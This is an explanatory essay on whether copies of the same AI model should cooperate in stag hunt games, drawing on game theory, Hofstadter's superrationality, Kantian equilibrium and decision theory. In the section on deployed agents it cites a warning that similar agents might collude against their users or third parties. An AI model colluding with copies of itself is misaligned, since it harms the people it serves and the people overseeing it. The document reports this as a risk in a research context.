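# Coordination between identical or similar AI agents in stag hunt games

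## The stag hunt and what it means for two players to be copies

In the stag hunt, two players each choose between a risky action, which has a high payoff only if the other player takes it too, and a safe action, which has a moderate payoff regardless. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where hunters can take a deer only if each stays at his post, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. Philosophers and economists use the game to model joint projects that everyone wants to succeed but nobody wants to attempt alone. When two AI agents run the same language model, each faces a partner that is in some sense itself, which raises the question of whether this gives them a reason to choose the risky action and hunt the stag.

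### The game and its payoffs

The two hunters, A and B, choose at the same time and cannot talk. If both hunt stag, each gets 5. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. These are the standard payoffs in this report. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

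In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets Rousseau's example beside one from David Hume that has the same structure. Two men sit in a boat with an oar each, and a man who rows while the other rests wastes his effort.

The better-known prisoner's dilemma makes a useful comparison. Its players choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
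| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. In game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for B, so if each player takes the better action, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating.

Neither hunting stag nor hunting hare is a dominant strategy in the stag hunt. A hunter who is sure that the other will hunt stag does best to hunt stag too, so the difficulty lies in being sure. Skyrms describes the prisoner's dilemma as a conflict between individual rationality and mutual benefit, and the stag hunt as a conflict between mutual benefit and personal risk.

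The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are also more closely related than they look. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma and supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each over the whole run, and two defectors expect 5 each. If a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector expects 7. These payoffs form a stag hunt in which playing trigger corresponds to hunting stag. Many situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas when played once therefore become stag hunts when the parties expect to meet again.

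### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy can be a single action or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action.

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare alone would drop from 5 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag alone would drop from 3 to 0. One hunting stag while the other hunts hare is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching to hare.

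There is one more. Let *p* be the probability that B hunts stag. Then A can expect

- from stag: 5 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 5*p*
- from hare: 3

The two are equal when *p* = 3/5. If both players hunt stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is the third equilibrium. Both hunt stag 36% of the time, both hunt hare 16% of the time, and in the remaining 48% one hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Each player averages only 3, which either could have had for certain by hunting hare.

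The number 3/5 matters more than the equilibrium it comes from because it is the break-even probability. A hunter should hunt stag if they think the other hunter is more than 60% likely to do so, and hare if they think it is less than 60% likely.

The game is symmetric, meaning that the payoffs depend on what the players do and not on which of them is called A. In all three equilibria, both players follow the same strategy, so knowing only that two copies follow the same strategy doesn't tell us which equilibrium they are in. Copies can also act differently despite having identical strategies, as they do almost half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

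### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by two standards. One is payoff dominance, which an equilibrium has if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. With the standard payoffs, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players hunt stag, because each gets 5 instead of the 3 they would get if both hunted hare.

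Risk dominance measures how robust an equilibrium is to uncertainty about what the other player will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that yields more on average when the other player is equally likely to choose either. Stag then yields 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 and hare yields 3, so hare is risk-dominant and the two standards select opposite equilibria.

The two standards conflict only at some payoffs. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games of this form, in which the safe action pays a fixed sum. With two players, hare is risk-dominant whenever it pays more than half of what a shared stag pays, and here it pays three fifths. If hare paid 2, stag would win on both standards. An equivalent test compares what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. Deviating from the stag equilibrium loses 2 and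 deviating from the hare equilibrium loses 3, so hare is risk-dominant.

Economists also express this fact as the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability that the partner hunts hare at which hunting stag is still a best reply. With the standard payoffs, it is 2/5.

### Why well-informed players can end at hare

Suppose A and B both know the payoffs, both reason well, and both know all this about each other. A should hunt stag if A thinks there is at least a 60% chance that B will. B will hunt stag if B thinks the same about A, which depends on what B thinks A thinks about B. This chain of beliefs never reaches a fact that settles what either should do. Hunting stag is rational if both expect stag, and so is hunting hare if both expect hare. Skyrms concludes that rational players may well hunt stag together, but only with "a measure of trust" in each other.

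One argument for choosing stag is that both players can see it is the better equilibrium, so each should expect the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a version of this argument, that the players know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could speak, so they can reach it without speaking. Van Damme and Carlsson find this unconvincing because it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the problem was to show why each of them separately should take the risk. They test the intuition with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Mutual acceptance is the better equilibrium, but you need to be 90% confident that the stranger will accept before accepting makes sense. Harsanyi and Selten eventually ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though, as van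 Damme and Carlsson note, they knew the justification was questionable.

There is even an argument that careful reasoning leads to hare. Suppose hare might be worth anything from less than 0 to more than 5, and each hunter gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of its value. A hunter whose reading is clearly below 0 hunts stag whatever the partner does, and one whose reading is clearly above 5 hunts hare. A hunter whose reading is just inside either limit knows that the partner's may be beyond it, and this possibility is enough to make the same choice best there too. Repeating this step extends both regions inwards until they meet. A hunter at the meeting point thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so stag is worth 2.5 on average. The hunter is indifferent at that point, so hare must be worth 2.5 as well. If hare is actually worth 3 and the errors are small, both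 hunters therefore choose it. Van Damme and Carlsson use reasoning of this kind to derive risk dominance from the choices of separate individuals. The argument depends on the private errors, which two programs reading the same payoff table don't have.

In experiments, people may not expect each other to choose stag even when both would gain from it. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students at the University of Manchester play ten rounds, each against a new opponent, with 1,000 points for a shared stag and 800 for hare. The study numbered the actions instead of naming them. Stag was riskier than in the standard game, with a break-even probability of 4/5. Without communication, pairs reached the stag equilibrium 2% of the time. When students could first say what they intended to do, without being bound by it, the figure rose to 70%.

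Communication helped much less in a second version of the game, in which a hare hunter earned 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 otherwise. It raised the frequency of the stag equilibrium only from 5.5% to 18.5%. The game theorist Robert Aumann had predicted this weak effect. A player who gains when the partner hunts stag will promise to hunt stag regardless of what they plan to do, so the promise carries no information. With the standard payoffs, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and gains nothing by misleading them.

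*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and added new ones. People hunted stag more often as its basin of attraction grew, but neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicted what a group would do. One of the new games had a break-even probability of about 0.62, very near that of the standard payoffs. When subjects played it alongside fifteen other games, the share choosing stag fell from 47% in the first round to 20% in the fifteenth, but when other subjects played only that game, the share rose to high levels with experience. I think this shows that the payoffs leave open what players expect each other to do, and that something outside the payoffs settles it.

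### What being a copy might add

A copy of an agent is an agent that runs the same decision procedure. An agent that knows its partner is a copy has information that the Manchester students lacked about theirs, and this information may fill the gap. If the two are so alike that they must act the same way, the outcomes in which they act differently are impossible. They can then only get 5 each by hunting stag or 3 each by hunting hare, so stag looks like the obvious choice. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the rule of picking the best action that all can take together, builds on this idea.

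An agent that believes it and its copy will act alike cannot conclude from that alone that the copy will hunt stag, because two copies that both hunt hare also act alike. To reach that conclusion, the agent has to treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may do that. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this dispute was long considered a philosophical curiosity, because game theory assumes that distinct agents decide independently, which is roughly true of humans. The assumption does not hold for two programs that share a decision-making module.

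Reasoning from the players' similarity can justify cooperation more easily in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff even to a player who is certain that the copy will cooperate, so the reasoning has to justify choosing a dominated action. In the stag hunt, it only has to raise the player's probability that the copy will hunt stag above 3/5.

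### Grades of sameness

How much an agent can infer about the other from their similarity depends on what they have in common. For language models, the relevant features are the weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds) and the prompt (the text the model receives). We need to distinguish four cases.

- Same weights and same prompt. This is the closest likeness available, and it takes more than a shared brand name. Kundu and colleagues require the same underlying model, the same quantization (the rounding of weights to save memory), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Even then the two agents may act differently, because a language model usually draws its output at random from probabilities that it computes. The agents share the probabilities and make separate draws.
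- Same weights and different prompts. One agent buys for a retailer and the other sells for a supplier, or both get the same game with the options in a different order. They are still copies, but they apply one procedure to different inputs, and either difference could change the choice.
- Same training method but separate training runs. A developer trains two models by one recipe from different random starting points, and their weights come out different. Since stag and hare are both stable, a shared recipe does not by itself guarantee that both models will settle on the same one.
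- Different systems with similar behaviour. Here the evidence of likeness is a track record. Kundu and colleagues give the example of two agents that returned the same responses, decisions and justifications 95% of the time in extensive tests. How much this tells either agent about a stag hunt depends on how closely the tests resembled one.

### Copies among deployed agents

These cases matter in practice because AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, rely on a small number of models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. One reason, according to Kundu and colleagues, is that users want one of the few most capable models. They also cite research that found that models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable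 to similar attacks, so agents may be alike even when their models come from different families.

Two such agents, writing code for different firms, could face a stag hunt. Each must decide whether to move its half of a shared system to a better interface that works only if both move. If only one moves, its work is wasted, but if neither does, the old interface keeps running. A habit of trusting one's copies would help both firms in this case. It could do harm in others, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties.

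Two models from the same family may not share weights, since each family contains several models of different sizes and dates. Exact copies are even rarer than models with shared weights. Kundu and colleagues say that an agent will seldom meet another exactly like itself. The two coding agents, for example, each have their own employer, instructions and half of the system to look after.

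## Superrationality: choosing the best common action

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced superrationality in a June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, and added second thoughts when he reprinted it in his book *Metamagical Themas*. He disliked the standard analysis of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players defect. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) argued roughly as follows.

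1. The game is symmetric, so both players face the same problem.
2. Both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.
3. Rational players who face the same problem reach the same answer.
4. The two players will therefore act alike, so the outcomes in which they act differently cannot happen.
5. Of the outcomes that remain, each player prefers the one that pays more, and should do their part in it.

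Hofstadter's argument depends mainly on the claim that rational players reach the same answer, which he defends by comparison with arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines what to do in a game, all rational players should reach the same decision, because every rational thinker has to accept a valid argument.

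Superrationality does not require one player's choice to affect another's, though many people think it does. Hofstadter illustrates this with a schoolgirl working on a division problem and a pile of sealed envelopes containing other pupils' answers to it. She first writes 49, then finds her mistake and corrects it to 39. The answers in the envelopes don't change, but she now expects them to be 39. In the same way, a player who is persuaded by reasoning not to defect should revise their guess about what the others chose, even if the others chose last week.

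### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter put the dilemma to twenty friends by letter. Each was to phone in a single choice, C or D, that would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them to earn as much as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

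Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in the repeated game, defected without qualms. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and wanted to cooperate, but kept returning to the thought that his choice would not affect anyone else's. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports had not used his argument either. One had tossed a coin, another did not want to appear in print as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said, in effect, that he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else.

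Scott Buresh came closest. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly forecast six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others but left the payoff calculation out of the prediction.

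Hofstadter was dismayed and concluded that nearly all his friends had missed the decisive step. He also wished his letter had stressed that everyone was rational and reading the same words, since it had said only that they were all about equally bright. The result is therefore weak evidence about players who satisfy his premises, but it does show that clever people facing the same problem do not necessarily choose alike. Two of the twenty picked at random would have made the same choice 56% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin.

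Hofstadter's friends still rejected the argument after he explained it. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his own clone. Hofstadter came to wonder whether his faith in superrationality was like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be either true or false. He suggested that ordinary logic may not decide the one-round dilemma, and that cooperation may be an extra axiom that a society can adopt or reject.

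### The argument in the two games

In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, two players who act alike get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so the superrational choice is to cooperate. But cooperating is a dominated action. A player who accepts this argument and expects the other to cooperate can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

Hofstadter replies that a player who defects because the other will cooperate has to expect the other to defect for the same reason, which removes the reason to defect. He compares this player to a music lover who can attend only one of two concerts and would like to hear about the other from Jane, a friend with exactly the same taste. The more alike they are, the more useful Jane's report would be, but the more certain it is that she will choose the same concert. Hofstadter's reply works only if the players reason alike to the very end, when both feel the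 temptation to defect.

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define a player of superrational type as one who is certain that the other player has the same type and will take the best common action. In the prisoner's dilemma this certainty does not produce cooperation, since a player who simply maximises their payoff will defect when certain that the other will cooperate. Tohmé and Viglizzo must therefore also assume that the players limit their own options to match their beliefs, so that each does what they expect of the other.

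The stag hunt needs no such addition, because the superrational choice, stag, is also the best reply to a partner who hunts stag. A player who expects the partner to hunt stag therefore can't get a higher payoff by switching to hare.

Hofstadter discussed a stag hunt, though he did not call it one. His mathematician friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty former classmates in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves all those who refrained with nothing. Hofstadter said he would obviously refrain, and was amazed that Wolf would push. He observes that people defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they hope the other player will act differently from them, whereas they push in Wolf's game because they fear that someone else will act differently.

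He also saw that similarity between the players can increase this fear. A player who feels a slight urge to push realises that the others probably feel it too. That makes pushing more sensible, and the others will realise this as well. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". A group of twenty is vulnerable to it because refraining is the better choice only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 89% likely to do so. The two-player stag hunt is less vulnerable. With the standard payoffs, a hunter who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will take hare still does better with stag, so a small doubt gives neither player a reason to switch and therefore does not grow.

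### What the stag hunt can do without

The case for hunting stag does not need all of Hofstadter's premises, because nobody gains by leaving the stag equilibrium. It can still hold if the players could act differently from each other. A hunter who regards the other's choice as already fixed and beyond influence can still have reason to hunt stag, if confident enough that the other will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, no prediction of the other player's choice could justify cooperating in this way.

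Rational players also don't have to agree every time for stag to be the better choice. Suppose the other hunter follows Hofstadter's rule with probability 4/5 and otherwise hunts hare. Hunting stag is then worth 5 × 4/5 = 4 on average, while hunting hare is worth 3. The players' knowledge of each other can be imperfect too, as long as each is more than 60% confident that the other will hunt stag.

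The hunter needs a reason to expect the other player to hunt stag, since two similar players could just as well both hunt hare. The hunter could believe that the other player will also compare the outcomes of both taking the same action and choose the action with the best outcome. Alternatively, the hunter could treat their own decision to hunt stag as evidence that the other will decide the same, an inference that evidential decision theory accepts and causal decision theory rejects.

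There also has to be a single best common action, as there is in the stag hunt. Tohmé and Viglizzo give a two-player game with three actions. The players get 3 each if both choose *a* or both choose *b*, 2 each if both choose *c*, and nothing if they choose differently. Both *a* and *b* satisfy the superrational rule, so one player may choose *a* while the other chooses *b*. If they cannot tell which to prefer and pick between them at random, they average 1.5 each, less than the 2 they would get by both choosing *c*. Ghislain Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) treats such ties as contradicting the premise that reasoning leads everyone to the same answer.

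### When the best common plan uses chance

Sometimes every definite action is bad if everyone takes it. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot contact each other. A player wins a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none of them do.

They do better if each sends with some probability *p*. A given player then wins with probability

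*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

which is the chance that this player sends and the other nineteen do not. Its rate of change is (1 − *p*)¹⁸(1 − 20*p*), which falls to zero at *p* = 1/20, where the chance of winning is highest. So each player should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. Each then has a 1.9% chance of winning, and there is a 38% chance that somebody wins.

A player who rolls the wrong number has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. If the other nineteen keep to the plan, a player who sends one whatever the roll wins 38% of the time. Hofstadter answers that a player who would do this never really decided to follow the die. But the plan, like cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is not an equilibrium. Tohmé and Viglizzo note that in every Nash equilibrium of this game, at least one player is certain to send a telegram.

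Chance does not help in the stag hunt. If both players hunt stag with probability *p* and draw separately, each can expect

5*p*² + 3(1 − *p*)

which is 5 when both always hunt stag and 3 when both always hunt hare. Between these extremes it first falls, to a low of 2.55 at *p* = 0.3, and climbs back to 3 only at *p* = 3/5. Two copies of a language model that share the same probabilities are in this position. If they both lean towards stag by less than 60%, they do worse than if they had both settled on hare.

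### Kantian equilibrium

Economists have their own version of the idea. In a Nash equilibrium, each player asks what is best for them given what the others do. The economist John Roemer proposes a different question, which is what strategy a player would like everyone to play. He names it after Immanuel Kant, who held that one should act only on principles that one could want everyone to follow. As Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, defines it, a simple Kantian equilibrium is a strategy *E*\* such that, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *E*,

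*Vᵢ*(*E*\*, …, *E*\*) ≥ *Vᵢ*(*E*, …, *E*)

where *Vᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. Every player compares only the cases in which all play the same strategy, just as Hofstadter's players do. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, accordingly treats Kantian and "Hofstadter" equilibria as one mathematical notion with different justifications. For Hofstadter, the players act alike because reason leads them to the same place. Roemer's players don't need any theory of each other's reasoning, because asking the Kantian question is simply how they choose. They need not be altruists either, since each asks what would be best for themselves.

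In a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, Gold (2020) points out that the definition selects stag for both players in the stag hunt. This pair of choices is also a Nash equilibrium, so a Kantian hunter and a Nash hunter who each expect their partner to choose stag will act identically. In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian equilibrium is mutual cooperation, while the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

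Kantian players do not always cooperate with certainty. If a lone defector in the comparison game got 6 instead of 3, two players who each cooperated with probability 2/3 would average 2.33, more than the 2 they would get if they were certain to cooperate. Roemer proves that this happens whenever the reward for defecting alone is high enough.

Gold objects that what counts as "the same strategy" depends on how one describes the strategies. When a phone call drops, two people who both call back get engaged signals, and two who both wait never reconnect. They can reconnect by using the same strategy only if it is described in a way such as "call back if you made the original call". The usual description of the stag hunt avoids this problem because both players choose "hunt stag" in the best outcome.

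Roemer doesn't think the Kantian question always makes sense to ask. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2018) argues that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution to a game that people really play only once. Kantian behaviour needs trust that others will behave the same way, which people build through experience or take from their culture. Most cooperators, in his view, are "conditional Kantians", who take the Kantian action once a large enough share of others do. He calls people who take it regardless "saints".

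With the standard payoffs, a purely self-interested hunter who meets partners at random behaves like a conditional Kantian with a threshold of 60%, whereas a self-interested player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. But thresholds alone do not start cooperation. Roemer describes a population of only conditional Kantians in which nobody cooperates because nobody will go first.

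An agent that adopts Kantian reasoning before others do can end up worse off. Roemer has claimed that Kantians drive Nash players to extinction in games of pure coordination, but Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, uses an explicit model of evolution to show that this does not always happen. In the stag hunt, an unconditional Kantian surrounded by hare hunters gets 0 in every encounter, while the hare hunters get 3.

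## What causal and evidential decision theory advise against a twin

Superrational and Kantian players choose as they would want everyone to choose. Most philosophers of rational choice ask instead what an agent should do given its beliefs about the other player. They disagree about whether an agent comparing its options should treat its own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The two theories recommend the same act in most ordinary decisions. They can disagree when the other player is a twin, which here means a copy with the same information (for a language model, the same weights and prompt).

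### Two ways to weigh an outcome

Both theories score an act by averaging its possible payoffs, but they weight the payoffs by different probabilities. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, puts them in a common framework. The agent lists its acts and a set of states, which are facts that affect the payoffs and that its act cannot influence. When two players choose without contact, the states are the other player's possible choices. Let *D*(*A*, *K*) be the payoff from act *A* in state *K*. Then

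- EDT recommends the act with the highest *V*(*A*) = Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) × *D*(*A*, *K*)
- CDT recommends the act with the highest *U*(*A*) = Σ Pr(*K*) × *D*(*A*, *K*)

where each sum runs over the states. Pr(*K* | *A*) is the probability of *K* given that the agent does *A*, so in EDT the weights can differ from one act to another. Pr(*K*) is the agent's overall probability for *K*, and in CDT the weights are the same for every act.

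The formulas give different results when an act is evidence for a state that it does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. The choices of two twins are like two tosses of one coin. A causal agent can accept that its choice is evidence about its twin's, but it doesn't treat that evidence as a reason for choosing either way, because its choice does not affect what the twin does.

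### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. For a predictor that is right nine times in ten, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives an evidential value of $900,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $101,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case.

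Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. Newcomb's problem requires only that the million depend on some process that could have served to predict the agent's choice, whether or not anyone actually makes a prediction. The clearest example is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The replica might be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. Another person in the same predicament is also a replica, though usually a poor one. A poor replica can be enough, because with these sums causal and evidential decision theory disagree as soon as the agent is more than 50.05% confident, on average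 over the two acts, that the other prisoner will decide as it does.

The comparison prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, because a player gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 more for defecting. Against a twin that is certain to act alike, EDT gives cooperating a value of 2 and defecting a value of 1. For CDT, let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates:

- *U*(cooperate) = 2*p*
- *U*(defect) = 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

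Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating for every value of *p*, so a causal agent defects against its twin whatever it believes. Lewis accepts this and would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

Leslie (1991) complains that Lewis does not follow his own points through. Suppose an exact double of you lives in another half of the universe and must do whatever you do. If you want a bird killed over there, you need only throw a stone at the matching bird here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and holds that it is as effective as real causing. A causalist will answer that the double was going to throw or not throw anyway. This answer commits the causalist to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but not to hunting hare in the stag hunt.

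### Acts that confirm themselves

In the stag hunt, CDT recommends stag if *p*, the agent's probability that its twin hunts stag, is above the break-even probability of 3/5, and hare if it is below. Until the agent has a value for *p*, CDT gives it no advice. EDT needs only the probability that the twin hunts stag given that the agent does. If that probability is 1, *V*(stag) is 5 and *V*(hare) is 3, so EDT recommends stag. It still does if the probability is 0.95, since *V*(stag) is then 4.75.

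The agent's value for *p* depends on what it expects to do itself. Let *x* be its probability that it will hunt stag. If it is certain that the twin will match it, then *p* = *x*. Gallow points out a similar dependence in Newcomb's problem in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. The more confident an agent is that it will take both boxes, the less it can expect from either act. But taking both always has the higher causal utility, by the same amount, so the ranking never changes. In the stag hunt, the ranking reverses at *x* = 0.6.

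Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories of this kind under the name "Decision Dependence". On these theories, what a person ought to do can depend on what they believe they are about to do. "Ought" here is relative to the person's beliefs, so a hungry party guest ought to eat food that he has no way of knowing is poisoned. For a causal agent facing its twin, hunting stag and hunting hare are both self-reinforcing, because expecting to do either one makes it the better choice.

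The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test that makes this exact. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has chosen it. In Skyrms's version, the agent calculates the causal utility of every act *B* using the probabilities it would have if it did *A*,

*U*(*B* | *A*) = Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) × *D*(*B*, *K*)

and *A* is ratifiable if *U*(*A* | *A*) is at least as high as *U*(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*. Against a twin that is certain to act alike, the figures are as follows.

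| Act the agent supposes it will do | Utility of that act | Utility of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating is the only one of the four that fails the test, because an agent that supposes it will cooperate expects its twin to cooperate too, and then prefers to defect.

Skyrms also proves that if an agent knows that it will maximise causal expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, it can be sure in advance that it will do something ratifiable. Such an agent can infer that it will defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it can't rule out either act from this self-knowledge.

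Some problems have no ratifiable act, unlike the stag hunt, which has two. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) discusses a well-known story in which a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. The appointment is based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better. Deciding on Damascus makes Aleppo look better for the same reason, so neither decision is stable.

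The closest case in philosophy to the twin stag hunt is Skyrms's "nice demon". A demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged a reward for that act. Act 1 yields 1 if predicted, act 2 yields 2 if predicted, and an act that was not predicted yields nothing. Skyrms notes that this can be read as a coordination game between the agent and the demon. Both acts are ratifiable. Suppose the agent is certain that the demon predicted correctly, and begins 90% confident that it predicted act 1. The causal utilities are then 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, so a causal agent chooses act 1 and gets 1. The evidential values are 1 and 2, so an evidential agent chooses act 2 and gets 2.

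Skyrms uses the demon to argue against Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells, who hoped that EDT and CDT would agree once an agent had finished deliberating. They thought the agent would by then know its own mind so well that its act would give it no further evidence. But an agent that is certain of a match gives a mismatch zero probability, and it can't raise that probability while it deliberates without exposing itself to a sure loss. A cunning bettor could buy a bet on a mismatch from it for nothing, wait until it thought a mismatch was possible, and sell the bet back at a profit. The agent therefore stays certain of a match as it deliberates, and EDT and CDT still disagree. In the stag hunt, a causal agent that has almost settled on hare values hare at 3 and stag at almost nothing, whereas an evidential agent just as close to choosing hare still values stag at 5.

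Skyrms concludes that cases like the nice demon are problematic for agents who know that they maximise causal expected utility, but that Newcomb's problem no longer is. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is already certain that it will take both boxes, so the probability that the opaque box is full given that it takes only that box is undefined, and EDT makes no rival recommendation. The disagreement between the two theories is therefore more persistent in the twin stag hunt than in the twin prisoner's dilemma, although both theories can endorse the better outcome in the stag hunt.

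### Deliberating about a twin

A causal agent that starts out undecided can still reach a decision, because thinking about the problem gives it information about itself. If stag looks better, the agent becomes more confident that it will hunt stag, and therefore that its twin will too. It should take these updated beliefs into account because, as Armendt puts it, a rational choice rests on all the relevant beliefs one has when making it.

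To follow the process, we need a rule for how fast the agent changes its mind. Many rules are possible. Armendt works with rules that "seek the good", an idea he credits to Skyrms: the agent raises its probability of an act exactly when the act looks better than its current overall prospects. Huttegger describes perhaps the simplest such rule, in which the probability changes in proportion to the difference in value between the two acts. He applies it to evidential values. With causal utilities and a twin that is certain to match, stag is worth 5*x* and hare 3, so one version of the rule is

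new *x* = *x* + 0.1 × (5*x* − 3)

with *x* stopping when it reaches 0 or 1. The table follows two agents through five steps, one starting at 0.5 and the other at 0.7.

| Step | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that starts at 0.5 values stag at 2.5 and hare at 3, so it shifts a little towards hare. It then expects its twin to do the same, which lowers the value of stag to 2.25, and so on until it is certain to hunt hare. The agent that starts at 0.7 values stag at 3.5, so it shifts towards stag instead. Until *x* reaches 0 or 1, its distance from 0.6 grows by half at every step. The factor of 0.1 affects only how fast this happens. Twins start from the same place and take the same steps, so they get 3 each if they start at 0.5 and 5 each if they start at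 0.7.

At exactly 0.6, stag and hare are both worth 3, so the agent has no reason to move. This is the game's mixed equilibrium. Any lean away from it grows as a causal hunter deliberates, so the hunter ends up choosing whichever option it favoured at the start. The man in the Damascus story also has a balance point, but suitable deliberation carries him towards it, because leaning either way gives him a reason to lean back. Slight doubt about whether the twin will match the hunter's choice hardly changes the result. If the twin acts alike only 95% of the time, the tipping point moves from 0.6 to about 0.61.

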